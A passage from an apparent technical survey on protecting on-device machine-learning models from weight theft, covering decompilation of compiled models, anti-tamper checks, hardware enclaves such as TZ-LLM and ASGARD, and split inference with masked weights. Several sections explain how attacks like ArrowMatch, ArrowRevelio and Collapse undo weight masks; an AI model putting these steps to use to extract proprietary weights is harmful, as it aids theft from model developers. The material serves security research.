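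Attackers can turn compiled models back into ordinary ones. *NeuroDeX* does this for programs compiled with TVM and GLOW. A general-purpose decompiler first translates the machine code into code that is closer to the source. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then identifies the kind of layer each function implements. Finally, the tool runs the program on any valid input and monitors its memory to recover the weights and the connections between layers.

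The researchers tried this on 88 programs with ordinary weights and recovered nearly identical models, after correcting some errors by hand. Identifying the layers and their settings took 41 to 305 seconds in the timed tests. The best earlier tool took about 3 to 13 times as long on average, depending on the compiler. The networks were image models with at most 138 million weights, much smaller than a language model. The tests did not include Zhou and Grundy's generated code.

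Quantization, which rounds weights to small whole numbers to save space, made recovery less exact. Across eight quantized programs, the recovered model's first choice matched the original's 72% of the time on average and 26.4% in the worst case. But a network of the same structure, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images, matched at most 0.6% of the time, so most of the attacker's gain came from the recovered weights.

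### Checks for debuggers and modified phones

All of these attacks on running models require watching or controlling the app. Many developers therefore add checks for a debugger, a jailbroken or rooted phone, or changes to the app's code. If a check finds any of these, the app can refuse to load the model. The checks take up little space, but they can lock out honest customers who have modified their phones.

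Some checks tie the model to one app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which packs the weights so that only a key derived from the app's digital signature can restore them. A thief who moves the model to another app gets poor predictions. MMGuard increased the model's start-up time by 449 milliseconds on average, or 50% to 69%. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps.

The checks run on the phone, so an attacker who controls it can remove them from the code or make them return the answer the app expects. MMGuard's code for creating the key and unpacking the weights is also on the phone. The checks do stop some automated attacks. The tool in *THEMIS*, which has to extract a model and rebuild the app around it, failed on 76 of 403 apps, which the researchers attributed to protection against rebuilt apps and unfamiliar decryption code.

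### Is raising the cost enough?

Companies that sell these defenses rarely claim that a determined attacker can't break them. They argue that each layer adds work until theft isn't worthwhile. Guardsquare's *Ensuring the Security of On-Device Machine Learning* (2024) claims that layers of protection make it "exponentially more difficult" to reach the model, but gives no supporting measurements.

Sun and colleagues' cost estimates for a face-recognition model give a rough idea of how long defenses must delay a thief to make theft uneconomical. They assumed an engineer costs $145,000 a year. At that rate, breaking the defenses would have to take one engineer more than five years to make theft as expensive as building the model. If the thief could instead buy a license at Face++'s prices, 4 to 17 months of work would cost as much as the first year's license. The attacks on disguised and compiled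 models took minutes once the tools existed. Building the tools took much longer, but an attacker who obtains one can skip that work.

So the argument holds best for models of modest value and attackers with easy alternatives. An ordinary user will probably give up on an encrypted file in a strange format. A competitor may prefer to buy a license or start from a public model, especially if copying could lead to a lawsuit. Frequent retraining also helps. If a thief needs three months to extract a model and the developer replaces it every two months, the stolen copy is already out of date and less useful. The argument is weaker for a model that a vendor sells to hundreds of apps, since the thief can attack whichever app protects it least.

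Encrypting and disguising a model no longer protects it once someone extracts and shares the weights. If extraction takes a year of an engineer's work, at $145,000, and a thousand people use the copy, the cost is $145 per user. The person who publishes the model may not want to profit from it. For a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, the developer therefore has to consider the most capable attacker who might share it, rather than the average one. Giving every phone a different key doesn't help, because the decrypted weights are the same on all of them.

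Sharing an attack tool does less damage than sharing the weights, because developers can respond by changing the app's protection. Guardsquare's products, for example, change the protective code with every build, which may break an attacker's script. But this only protects weights that nobody has copied yet. Attacks can also become easier after the app has shipped, as language models take over work that used to need an expert.

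Developers should be cautious about defenses that nobody has broken. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half the defenses but only about a quarter of the attacks concerned theft of intellectual property. Some of the defenses may have survived only because few people have tried to break them.

### Watermarks

A watermark can help an owner prove that someone stole a model, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The owner changes the model so that it gives a particular wrong answer to inputs with a secret mark, such as a small square in the corner of an image. If a suspect's model gives the same wrong answer to marked inputs, it is probably a copy. The owner can run this test without seeing the suspect's weights.

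Developers normally add a watermark by training the model further, which is easy before release. It is much harder for an app store or anyone else who has only the finished app, because TensorFlow Lite files are read-only and lack the functions needed for training. *THEMIS* rebuilds the model in an editable form and calculates new weights for one of its layers without training. It marked the models in 327 of 403 apps, or 81%. According to Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS* can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12.76% when the app doesn't include the list of categories the model recognizes. They also note that a thief can hide the mark by converting the model or by altering its inputs and outputs. The owner has to find the copy before testing it, so a watermark is of little use against a thief who runs the model in private.

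## Tying a model to a device's hardware

Software defenses can't keep a model's weights from someone who controls the phone's operating system, but phones contain hardware that can hold secrets the operating system can't read. A developer can use this hardware to make a copied model file useless on any other device. On some phones, the hardware can also hide the weights while the model runs, but few app developers have access to that protection.

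### From server to phone

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, give an unusually complete account of how a model can travel safely from a server to a phone. Their system sends the whole model through an encrypted channel set up for one phone. A developer with many users could instead encrypt the model once, put it on an ordinary download server, and encrypt only the short key separately for each phone. Delivery then has five steps:

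1. The phone starts up. Code built into the chip checks the maker's signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. This is secure boot.
2. A program in the TEE sends the server an attestation that covers a temporary public key and shows whether the phone is locked to its maker's software.
3. The server checks the attestation and encrypts the model's key with the public key.
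4. The TEE recovers the model's key. It then encrypts the key again under a hardware-bound key and stores the result, so the model can later start without a connection.
5. The phone loads the encrypted model into the TEE, which decrypts and runs it.

Each step depends on an assumption that may turn out to be false:

| Step | Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The boot software has no flaw that lets in unsigned code | An attacker can replace the TEE's software |
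| Proof of identity | The signing key has never left a genuine phone | An ordinary computer can pose as a phone and receive the model's key |
| Encrypting the key | The server confirms that the public key belongs to the approved program | An attacker can substitute their own public key |
| Recovering the key | Only the approved program can use the hardware-bound key | Another program on the phone can get the model's key |
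| Running the model | The TEE's memory is private and its software has no exploitable bug | An attacker can copy the weights without any key |

Even when secure boot works, it only proves which software the phone started with. *FlexServe* notes that the Linux kernel, the core of Android, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. An owner who exploits one of these vulnerabilities after start-up can control the operating system while the phone still reports itself as locked, so the server would send it the model's key. The weights then stay secret only if the phone decrypts them inside a TEE.

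### What app developers can use

Phones already have most of the parts needed for these steps. At the factory, chipmakers write a secret number into tiny fuses on each chip. The chip's encryption circuits can use this number, but software can't read it. Secure boot is also standard. *MATEE* (2026), a paper on TrustZone, explains that Google's version, Android Verified Boot, checks signatures at each stage of start-up and uses the TEE for secure storage.

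Any Android app can use the hardware-backed keystore. The app asks the phone to create a key inside the TEE or, on some phones, in a separate security chip. The app can then use the key but can't read it. The phone can also give the app a signed statement about the key and the phone's state, which the developer's server can check. On iPhones, apps can create keys in the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor with its own fused secret. Apple also offers a service that lets a server check that it is communicating with a genuine copy of the app on an Apple device.

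The app uses the hardware-bound key to recover the model's key, then decrypts the weights in its own ordinary memory, because neither the keystore nor the Secure Enclave will run a developer's model. Someone who controls the operating system can still copy the weights from that memory.

Bang and Lee's device-binding system has the same limit. It encrypts a few important layers of a model and keeps the key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many computers. In a test on an Arm board, the protected model wouldn't work on other hardware, and the protection added only a modest delay to loading. The model still ran in ordinary software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using such hardware to license weights to one device, so that a customer can't transfer them to another device. That would stop customers from sharing the protected file, but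 not from sharing weights copied out of memory.

To hide the weights while the model runs, a developer needs to put code inside an isolated part of the phone. On phones with TrustZone, this usually requires the phone maker's cooperation. FlexServe, for instance, runs as a trusted program that the phone maker has signed. A company that sells one app for many brands of phone would need an agreement with each maker.

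Newer Android phones also offer protected virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a small program called a hypervisor separates it from everything else on the phone. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, the hypervisor keeps the virtual machine's data confidential even if someone has compromised the main Android system. Google's hypervisor is called pKVM, and Qualcomm uses its own, Gunyah, on its chips.

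Only some Android devices support these virtual machines, and third-party apps can't normally create them. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*, only privileged apps can create them on Android 14, and only preinstalled apps can on Android 15. Google or a phone maker can therefore protect its own models this way, but a developer who distributes an app through a store can't.

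| Hardware feature | Can a third-party app use it? | Can it hide the weights while the model runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fused keys and secure boot | Indirectly, through the services below | No |
| Android's hardware-backed keystore | Yes | No, it protects only keys |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Yes, for creating and using keys | No, apps can't run their own code there |
| TrustZone | Only if the phone maker signs the program | Yes |
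| Android's protected virtual machines | Not on Android 14 or 15, unless preinstalled | Yes |

### Why large models don't fit

Even a phone maker with full access to TrustZone has trouble running a language model in it, because its secure memory is too small. Moon and colleagues put the usual size at 10 to 32 MB, which is enough for small programs that manage keys or check fingerprints. For a model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, the weights alone take up 1.5 GB, about 50 to 150 times as much.

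The model also needs working memory for the conversation so far and for intermediate results. Wang and colleagues measured about 330 MB of working memory for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, when it processed a 512-token prompt. That is ten times the larger TrustZone figure, and it excludes the weights.

A phone maker could permanently reserve more secure memory, but other apps would lose it. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB just after start-up. The remaining 7.2 GB would not hold Llama-3-8B at 8 bits per weight. On a test board, reserving 8 GB for a model cut the speed of a database program by 43%.

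Reserving memory only when the model runs is slow, because TrustZone can protect only a few regions and each must be one continuous block. Ordinary use scatters data across memory, so the operating system has to clear a block first. *FlexServe* reports that obtaining 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory in scattered pieces.

Speed is a bigger problem than memory. Phones have a neural processing unit, or NPU, which is a processor designed for AI calculations. Phone makers normally assign it to the main operating system, because camera and photo apps need it, so a model in TrustZone has to use the slower general-purpose processor. Wang and colleagues timed each step for Llama-3-8B with a 512-token prompt:

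| Step in a simple TrustZone version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Starting the software | 2.3 |
| Obtaining secure memory | 4.4 |
| Reading the weights from storage | 4.1 |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 |
| Processing the prompt without the NPU | 164.6 |

The user would wait almost three minutes for the first word. Decryption accounts for less than a second of that, so faster decryption would hardly help.

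### How TZ-LLM borrows memory and the accelerator

TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues first released in November 2025, lets the TEE borrow memory and the NPU from the phone's main system. It sets aside an area of memory that ordinary apps may use while the model is idle, but only for data that the operating system can move. When a prompt arrives, the operating system moves that data elsewhere and loads encrypted weights in its place. The TEE checks that the newly freed memory adjoins the block it already holds, blocks the main system's access to it and decrypts the weights. When the phone needs the memory back, the TEE wipes it before returning it.

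The main system thus handles most of the work without having access to decrypted weights. The model can also start running before all its weights are loaded. A language model uses its layers in the same order every time, so TZ-LLM can run one layer while it prepares the next. If memory allows, it keeps the first layers ready for the next prompt. This approach works less well for mixture-of-experts models because TZ-LLM loads all their weights, even though each token uses only some of them.

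Borrowing the NPU takes more care. The software that controls it runs to about 60,000 lines, and any bug in code that has access to the weights could leak them. Wang and colleagues left that software in the main system, where it continues to schedule jobs, and wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines for the TEE. When it is the model's turn, the TEE takes these steps:

1. It blocks the main system from controlling the NPU.
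2. It waits for any job already running to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the secure memory and starts the model's job.

If the TEE opened the secure memory too early, a job that the main system had already started could use the NPU to copy the weights out. The TEE also numbers its jobs so that a hostile operating system can't repeat them or run them out of order.

The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small circuit board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and a modest NPU. They used OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, and four open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights: TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. At 8 bits per weight, the models took up 1.0 to 7.9 GB. The researchers had other programs occupy much of the memory during the tests to create worst-case conditions for TZ-LLM.

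They measured the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for an answer to begin, and the decoding speed, which is how fast the rest of the answer appears. They compared TZ-LLM with a simple TrustZone version and two unprotected ones:

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple TrustZone version, no NPU | 77% to 91% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
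| Unprotected, loading weights from storage | 2.5% to 55.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Unprotected, weights already in memory | 13% to 19% longer for 512-token prompts, with an overhead of up to 8.5 times for shorter ones | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

TZ-LLM is probably most fairly compared with the unprotected version that loads its weights from storage, since few phones can keep a large model in memory all day. TZ-LLM's delay was greatest, at 22% to 55%, for medium-length prompts of 128 tokens. The phone spends most of its time reading from storage with shorter prompts and calculating with longer ones, and in both cases TZ-LLM can do much of its extra work at the same time.

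Even a 91% reduction would leave a wait of about 16 seconds before the first word of Llama-3-8B's answer to a 512-token prompt. The protection accounts for little of that wait, since the unprotected version on the same board was only 10% to 15% faster. A phone with a better NPU would answer sooner, but the protection might then make up a larger share of the delay, because less of its work could be done while the NPU was calculating.

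TZ-LLM also slows other programs while it moves their data. Scores on a standard set of speed tests fell by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt.

*FlexServe*, from the same institute in Shanghai, avoids moving the data. A hypervisor hides individual pages of memory from the main system, so they don't have to form a continuous block. This cut the time to obtain 8 GB of memory from 6.44 seconds to 0.57. Answers began 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast as in a TrustZone version that used the NPU but still needed continuous memory. That version resembled TZ-LLM, but the researchers did not test TZ-LLM itself.

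Wang and colleagues had considered this method and rejected it because the hypervisor's extra checks slow every program on the phone. In their tests the slowdown averaged 2.0% and reached 9.8%. *FlexServe* reports a similar average of 2.5%, but its system switches the checks off when nobody has used the model for a while, which makes it attractive for a phone whose owner uses the model only occasionally. The system also requires trusting the hypervisor as well as TrustZone.

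### ASGARD and virtual machines

ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine, based on technology Android already uses. The virtual machine starts only if the phone is genuine and locked and the model's provider has signed the software inside. The phone gives the virtual machine one key to prove its identity to the provider and another to encrypt the model before shutting down. The second key is the same at every start, so the phone only has to download the model once.

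The hypervisor then gives the virtual machine the whole NPU. Only one program can use the NPU at a time, and the hypervisor resets it between programs so that no weights remain inside. Because the virtual machine runs a version of Linux, it can use the NPU maker's own software unchanged, which TrustZone's specialized operating systems can't. Moon and colleagues removed everything the model didn't need, leaving just 17.4 MB of software.

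The researchers tested six small models for recognizing images and processing text on an RK3588S, a close relative of the chip used for TZ-LLM. At first, the protection slowed one of the text models by 34%. The NPU had to hand operations it couldn't perform to the main processor, and each handover passed through the phone's main system. Grouping these operations reduced that model's handovers from 38 to 20 and its slowdown to 3.3%. After this change, the six models ran between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than without protection.

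These results don't show that ASGARD would work as well for a language model that answers questions. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, a third of what a 3-billion-weight model needs for its weights alone, and the largest models with reported memory use needed about 55 MB. ASGARD also needs to be adapted to each new chip. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, the hypervisor would have to reset the AI accelerator through TrustZone, which could take longer.

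### Checking that a device runs the right model

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks that a device is running the language model its maker approved, but doesn't keep the model's weights secret. It addresses the case where a company sells a device with its own model installed and a reseller replaces that model with another. The company may have designed the hardware for its own model, and customers will blame the company if the replacement behaves badly.

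Before release, the company slightly adjusts each layer so that certain secret inputs produce outputs containing a hidden signature. While the model runs in ordinary memory, the TEE regularly picks a few layers at random, copies them into its own memory and tests them with the secret inputs. If a signature is wrong, the device stops the model.

Suppose a model has n layers, an attacker has changed t of them, and each round tests k. The chance that r rounds all miss the changed layers is

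P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, four of them changed and four tested each time, one round misses the change 61% of the time. Ten rounds all miss it only 0.7% of the time. With a round every 100 tokens, that takes 1,000 tokens of output. An attacker who replaces the whole model would fail the first test.

AttestLLM's checks made each token take 8% to 9% longer on average in tests with six models of 1 to 15 billion weights. Running the models inside a small TEE, one piece at a time, added 473% to 626% to the time per token. That comparison favors AttestLLM because it leaves out systems that, like TZ-LLM, borrow memory and the NPU. A model in ordinary memory also has much less protection than one inside a TEE.

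AttestLLM also relies on the main operating system to report which parts of memory hold the model. An owner who takes control of the operating system could falsify these reports and copy the weights. AttestLLM suits a company worried about resellers, but protecting against theft requires a system that hides the weights.

### What a device's owner can still do

The four systems assume different attackers, so their names and speeds say little about which one is safer:

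| System | What it protects | Is the main operating system trusted? | Attacks it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Secrecy of the weights | No | Physical attacks on memory, side channels |
| FlexServe | Secrecy and integrity of the weights and of data in the TEE | Only at start-up | Physical attacks, side channels |
| ASGARD | Secrecy of the weights | No | Physical attacks, side channels |
| AttestLLM | The maker's control over which model runs | Yes | Tampering with the TEE, side channels |

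A side channel is an indirect clue to what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses.

ASGARD is meant to keep out malicious device owners, according to Moon and colleagues' conference slides. But the paper excludes physical attacks, which an owner can attempt because they have the device. ASGARD, TZ-LLM and FlexServe defend against an owner who attacks through software, even one who has taken over the operating system, but not against one who opens the case.

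Because TrustZone doesn't encrypt secure memory, the memory chips hold the decrypted weights as plain numbers while the model runs. The chips also keep their contents briefly after losing power, so an attacker can carry out a cold-boot attack by restarting the device or removing the chips and reading what remains. Someone with the right equipment might also intercept the signals between the memory and the processor, though many phones make this harder by stacking the two chips. Attacks that disturb the processor to make it skip a security check matter most for devices that an enemy may capture.

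Side channels seem less urgent for now. TZ-LLM reveals to the main system the size of each part of the model and how long each NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues note that this may expose the model's structure but not its weights, and they knew of no public case in which a side channel was used to steal an on-device language model's weights. Moon and colleagues add that attacks that recover weights tend to require physical access. This is much less reassuring when the attacker is the device's owner, who has that access, than when it is a malicious app.

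The owner also has plenty of time to look for bugs in the TEE's software. ASGARD trusts everything in TrustZone, because on these chips TrustZone can read the virtual machine's memory. A single flaw in a phone maker's TrustZone software could therefore expose the model, even though the model runs outside TrustZone. The maker can fix the flaw in an update, but an owner may refuse to install it. The server can deny new keys to phones with outdated software, but a phone that already holds a key can keep using it offline. Since the decrypted weights are the same on every phone, the attacker needs to succeed only on the least secure type of phone that the developer supports.

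A developer can reduce this risk by sending the model only to phones with a good security record and recent updates, but this excludes some customers. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a newer hardware feature, may also help. It encrypts the memory of protected virtual machines and separates them from TrustZone's software. According to Moon and colleagues, it would protect a model against someone reading the memory chips and against a compromised TrustZone system. They found no hardware that supported it when they published in early 2025, and older phones can't gain it through a software update.

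## Splitting a model between secure hardware, device and cloud

Running a whole model in a TEE, as TZ-LLM does, means changing how the device shares its memory and NPU. Partitioning instead keeps the secrets and the light calculations in the TEE, while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) or NPU outside it does the heavy calculations with disguised weights. The device's owner can watch everything the outside processor does, so the safety of the weights depends on how hard the disguise is to undo.

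*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes such splits as the mainstream approach, partly because GPUs with confidential computing are still hard to get. On most phones, a split still needs the phone maker's cooperation. Most published timings come from desktop PCs with SGX, Intel's TEE.

### The bargain

Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Game of Arrows* that about 66% of all operations are multiplications involving weights, about 25% multiply intermediate results by each other, and less than 8% are everything else.

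Let W be the table of weights in one layer and X the layer's input, so that the layer has to calculate XW. A split system does this in three steps:

1. The TEE disguises W with a secret mask and releases the result, O(W).
2. The GPU calculates X·O(W) and returns it.
3. The TEE uses the mask to recover XW, then does the layer's lighter operations itself.

This only helps if masking and recovery take much less work than calculating XW. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the most obvious mask fails. The TEE fills a table R, the same size as W, with random numbers and releases W + R. This hides the weights well, but the GPU returns XW + XR, and the TEE has to subtract XR. Because R is as big as W, calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE saves no work by using the GPU. It would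 also need enough secure memory for a mask the size of the model.

Practical schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, which the TEE can undo cheaply. Attackers look for whatever that structure leaves visible.

### A small example

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its columns, (1, 3) and (2, 4), each produce one of the layer's outputs. The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The released table has the rows (10, 2) and (20, 6).

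For the input (1, 1), the GPU adds up each column and returns (30, 8). The TEE swaps them back to get (8, 30), then divides by 2 and 5 to get (4, 6), which is correct because 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the TEE would do 768 divisions for each token, while the GPU would do 589,824 multiplications.

However, the mask has a weakness because it doesn't change the columns' directions. If each column is drawn as an arrow from the origin, (10, 20) points in the same direction as (2, 4), and (2, 6) in the same direction as (1, 3). Scaling changed only the arrows' lengths, and swapping changed only their order.

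The TEE also needs to hide each layer's input. A layer's true output determines the next layer's input, so someone who could read every input might work back to the weights. Wang and colleagues reuse an earlier solution, in which the TEE adds random numbers r to the input and later subtracts a precomputed r·O(W) from the GPU's result. If the input is (1, 1) and r = (5, 2), the GPU receives (6, 3) and returns (120, 30), and the TEE subtracts (90, 22) to get (30, 8). The precomputation can itself be a weak point, as the title of *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* suggests.

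### Early splits

Most of the first systems left part of the model outside the TEE in plaintext. Their designers assumed that a thief couldn't do much with an incomplete model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with an attacker who also had a public model.

Many developers fine-tune a public model on private data. An attacker can download the same public model, or one with an equivalent structure, and copy in the weights that the split leaves exposed, keeping the public values for the rest. The attacker then queries the protected model, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples it was trained on, and trains the patched model on the answers.

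Zhang and colleagues sorted ten earlier systems into five types and attacked one of each, using three image-recognition networks and four sets of images. They compared the results with a black-box attack, in which the attacker had the public model and the same number of answers but no private weights:

| System | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the surrogate, as a multiple of the black-box result |
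|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest scaled by a secret number | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The light operations, with the other layers shuffled and scaled | 4.28 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

ShadowNet was no better than no protection, because the attacker could use the public model to undo its disguise and recover 95% of the hidden weights. The ratios are so large partly because the black-box attacker had few answers to learn from. For ResNet18, on a test with 100 kinds of image, the black-box surrogate was right 15% of the time, the surrogate built from DarkneTZ's exposed layers 70%, and the unprotected model 82%.

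Moving more of the model into the TEE usually helps only once nearly all of it is there. The four systems with an adjustable split had to do an average of between 82% and 95% of the model's calculations in the TEE to reduce the attacker to the black-box level. The share needed was also hard to predict. Protecting the last layers of one network meant doing 100% of the calculations in the TEE for one set of images and 39% for another.

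Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to splitting a model after training it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so both parts end up containing private information. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and adds small private parts, called slices, between its layers. Only the slices learn from the private data, and only the TEE holds them. Training starts with many slices and removes the least useful ones, as long as accuracy stays close to the original.

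With TEESlice, a thief who copies everything outside the TEE gets a model that was already public. Surrogate models trained against TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those trained against a fully hidden model, and a separate test with up to 30,000 answers found no significant difference between the two. TEESlice did about 5% of the calculations in the TEE. On a desktop PC, it ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a model entirely inside SGX, but unprotected models ran 1.4 to 12 times as fast as TEESlice.

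TEESlice's main drawback is that the developer has to plan for it during training. It can't protect a model that is already finished, and it needs a suitable public model to build on. Accuracy barely changed on average, but in the worst case it fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

### Masking every exposed weight

Other researchers kept the usual way of training and looked for better masks. Four of their schemes come up repeatedly:

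| Scheme | What it does to a layer's weights |
|---|---|
| SOTER (2022) | Multiplies each exposed layer by a secret number, which changes regularly |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Shuffles the columns, in a different order for each layer |
| TSQP (2025) | Trains the weights to look less like the public model's, then hides a scaling factor |
| LoRO (2025) | Adds a mask made by multiplying two thin tables together |

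SOTER, TransLinkGuard and TSQP leave the direction of each released column unchanged, but *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes it with a mask designed to alter every weight yet take little computation to remove. It adds ABᵀ to the weights, where A and B are tables that each have as many rows as the layer has inputs but only a few columns. The number of columns is the rank of the mask. With 768 inputs and a rank of 2, the two tables hold 3,072 numbers, while a full random mask would hold 589,824. The TEE can remove the mask by calculating XA and then multiplying by Bᵀ, which takes 1/192 of the work of removing a full mask.

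Xiong and colleagues reported that LoRO slowed the model by a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running the whole model in the TEE. The attacker's relative accuracy was 0.94 with LoRO and at least 3.37 with earlier methods. However, Xiong and colleagues chose the attack used in their test, and later attackers had seen LoRO's masking method.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, exploits the weakness shown in the small example. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's columns. On a scale where identical directions score 0 and unrelated ones about 1, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest column. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to a public one by comparing their directions.

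Suppose the public version of the small model has the columns (1, 2.9) and (2, 4.1). The released column (10, 20) points in almost the same direction as (2, 4.1), and (2, 6) in almost the same direction as (1, 2.9), so the attacker learns the original order. Shrinking each released column to the length of its public match gives about (0.97, 2.91) and (2.04, 4.08), close to the private values of (1, 3) and (2, 4). A little training on the model's own answers corrects most of the remaining error.

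The researchers tested ArrowMatch against five schemes, including SOTER, TransLinkGuard and TSQP, on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The surrogates averaged 1.67 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.70 for unprotected models. TransLinkGuard made no difference on the largest model, GPT2-XL. The surrogate and the unprotected model both scored 94.95% at judging whether a text was positive or negative, while the black-box surrogate scored 66.97%.

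TSQP did slightly better than the others because it trains the weights to differ from the public model's. But fine-tuning is useful because it keeps what the public model has learned, so the developer can't move the weights far without making the model less accurate.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret column v, and shuffles the result:

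released column = p·w + q·v

Here w is the original column, and p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The TEE undoes the mask by calculating X·v once and subtracting the right multiple from each output. On a desktop PC, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside SGX and 4.3 seconds with a split that didn't hide the weights. The accuracy of ArrowMatch's surrogates fell to 1.10 times the black-box accuracy.

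ArrowCloak's designers also made a mathematical argument for its security, linking it to learning with errors, a problem of solving equations that contain small random mistakes. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and have built many encryption systems on it. If breaking ArrowCloak were as hard, developers would have had a much stronger reason to trust it than its success against one attack.

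### Why one shared mask wasn't enough

A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) showed that the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security was wrong and that its mask was easy to remove. A valid proof would show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve the learning with errors problem. The argument only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem, and the rewritten equation didn't meet the problem's conditions because its supposedly random parts all depended on the same private weights.

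Their attack, ArrowRevelio, relies on ArrowCloak adding the same column v everywhere. Since v combines many of the layer's columns, it is so large that the released columns vary mostly along its direction. The attacker can find that direction from the released weights alone, using singular value decomposition. In the layers the researchers measured, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The attacker then removes this direction from the public and released columns and matches what remains, much as ArrowMatch does.

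ArrowRevelio matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns across six combinations of model and task. Its recovered version of BERT, a text model with 110 million weights, gave the same answer as the original on 99.54% of test inputs. The attack on BERT took under 12 seconds and required no queries to the protected model.

An obvious repair is to use several secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT:

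| Secret columns per layer | Answers that matched the original | TEE's extra work, as a share of doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The test had only two possible answers, so 48% is about what guessing would give. The attack did not fail until the mask no longer saved any computation. These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, not measured times, but the problem is the same as with a full random mask.

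### Four masks and one formula

Zhou and colleagues stopped attacking schemes one by one and asked what all of them had in common. In September 2026 they showed that the masking step in seven published schemes, including SOTER, TransLinkGuard, TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak, uses only four basic masks:

| Mask | What it does | What the TEE does to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, S | Changes a small fraction of the weights | Subtracts the effect of those few changes |
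| Low-rank mask, L | Adds the product of two thin tables | Subtracts two small multiplications |
| Scaling, D | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each output by that number |
| Shuffle, Π | Changes the order of the columns | Restores the order of the outputs |

A developer might hope that a long enough sequence of these masks would be safe. Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient sequence reduces to one formula:

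O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

In the proof, all the scalings and shuffles combine into a single scaling D and a single shuffle Π. This works because two scalings in a row equal one scaling, two shuffles in a row equal one shuffle, and a shuffle followed by a scaling equals some other scaling followed by the same shuffle.

The added masks can move to the front of the sequence. Adding 10 to a weight after multiplying it by 5, for example, is the same as adding 2 before multiplying. A sparse mask stays sparse when it moves, and a low-rank mask keeps the same rank. If the sequence is short enough for the TEE to undo with little computation, the sparse masks add up to one that is fairly sparse, and the low-rank masks to one of fairly low rank. A single well-chosen S, L, D and Π can therefore do the same masking as several layers, so an attack on the formula works against every scheme in the family.

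### How Collapse works

The Collapse attack exploits what each mask leaves unchanged. Scaling and shuffling never mix columns, so each released column still comes from one original column. A sparse mask leaves nearly all the weights as they were. A low-rank mask changes each column in only a few directions.

Collapse also exploits the fact that many schemes regularly change their secret masks to keep an attacker from studying one for long. The weights underneath stay the same, so each new mask gives the attacker another view of them. Collapse compares these views in three stages.

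The attacker first works out which columns in two views come from the same original column. To do this, the attacker takes a group of columns from each view and counts how many independent directions the two groups contain together. If each group has 80 columns and the low-rank masks have rank 2, groups from the same 80 original columns contain 84 directions, 80 from the weights and 2 from each mask. If one original column differs, the count rises to 85. The attacker can therefore line up the two views by swapping columns and tracking the count.

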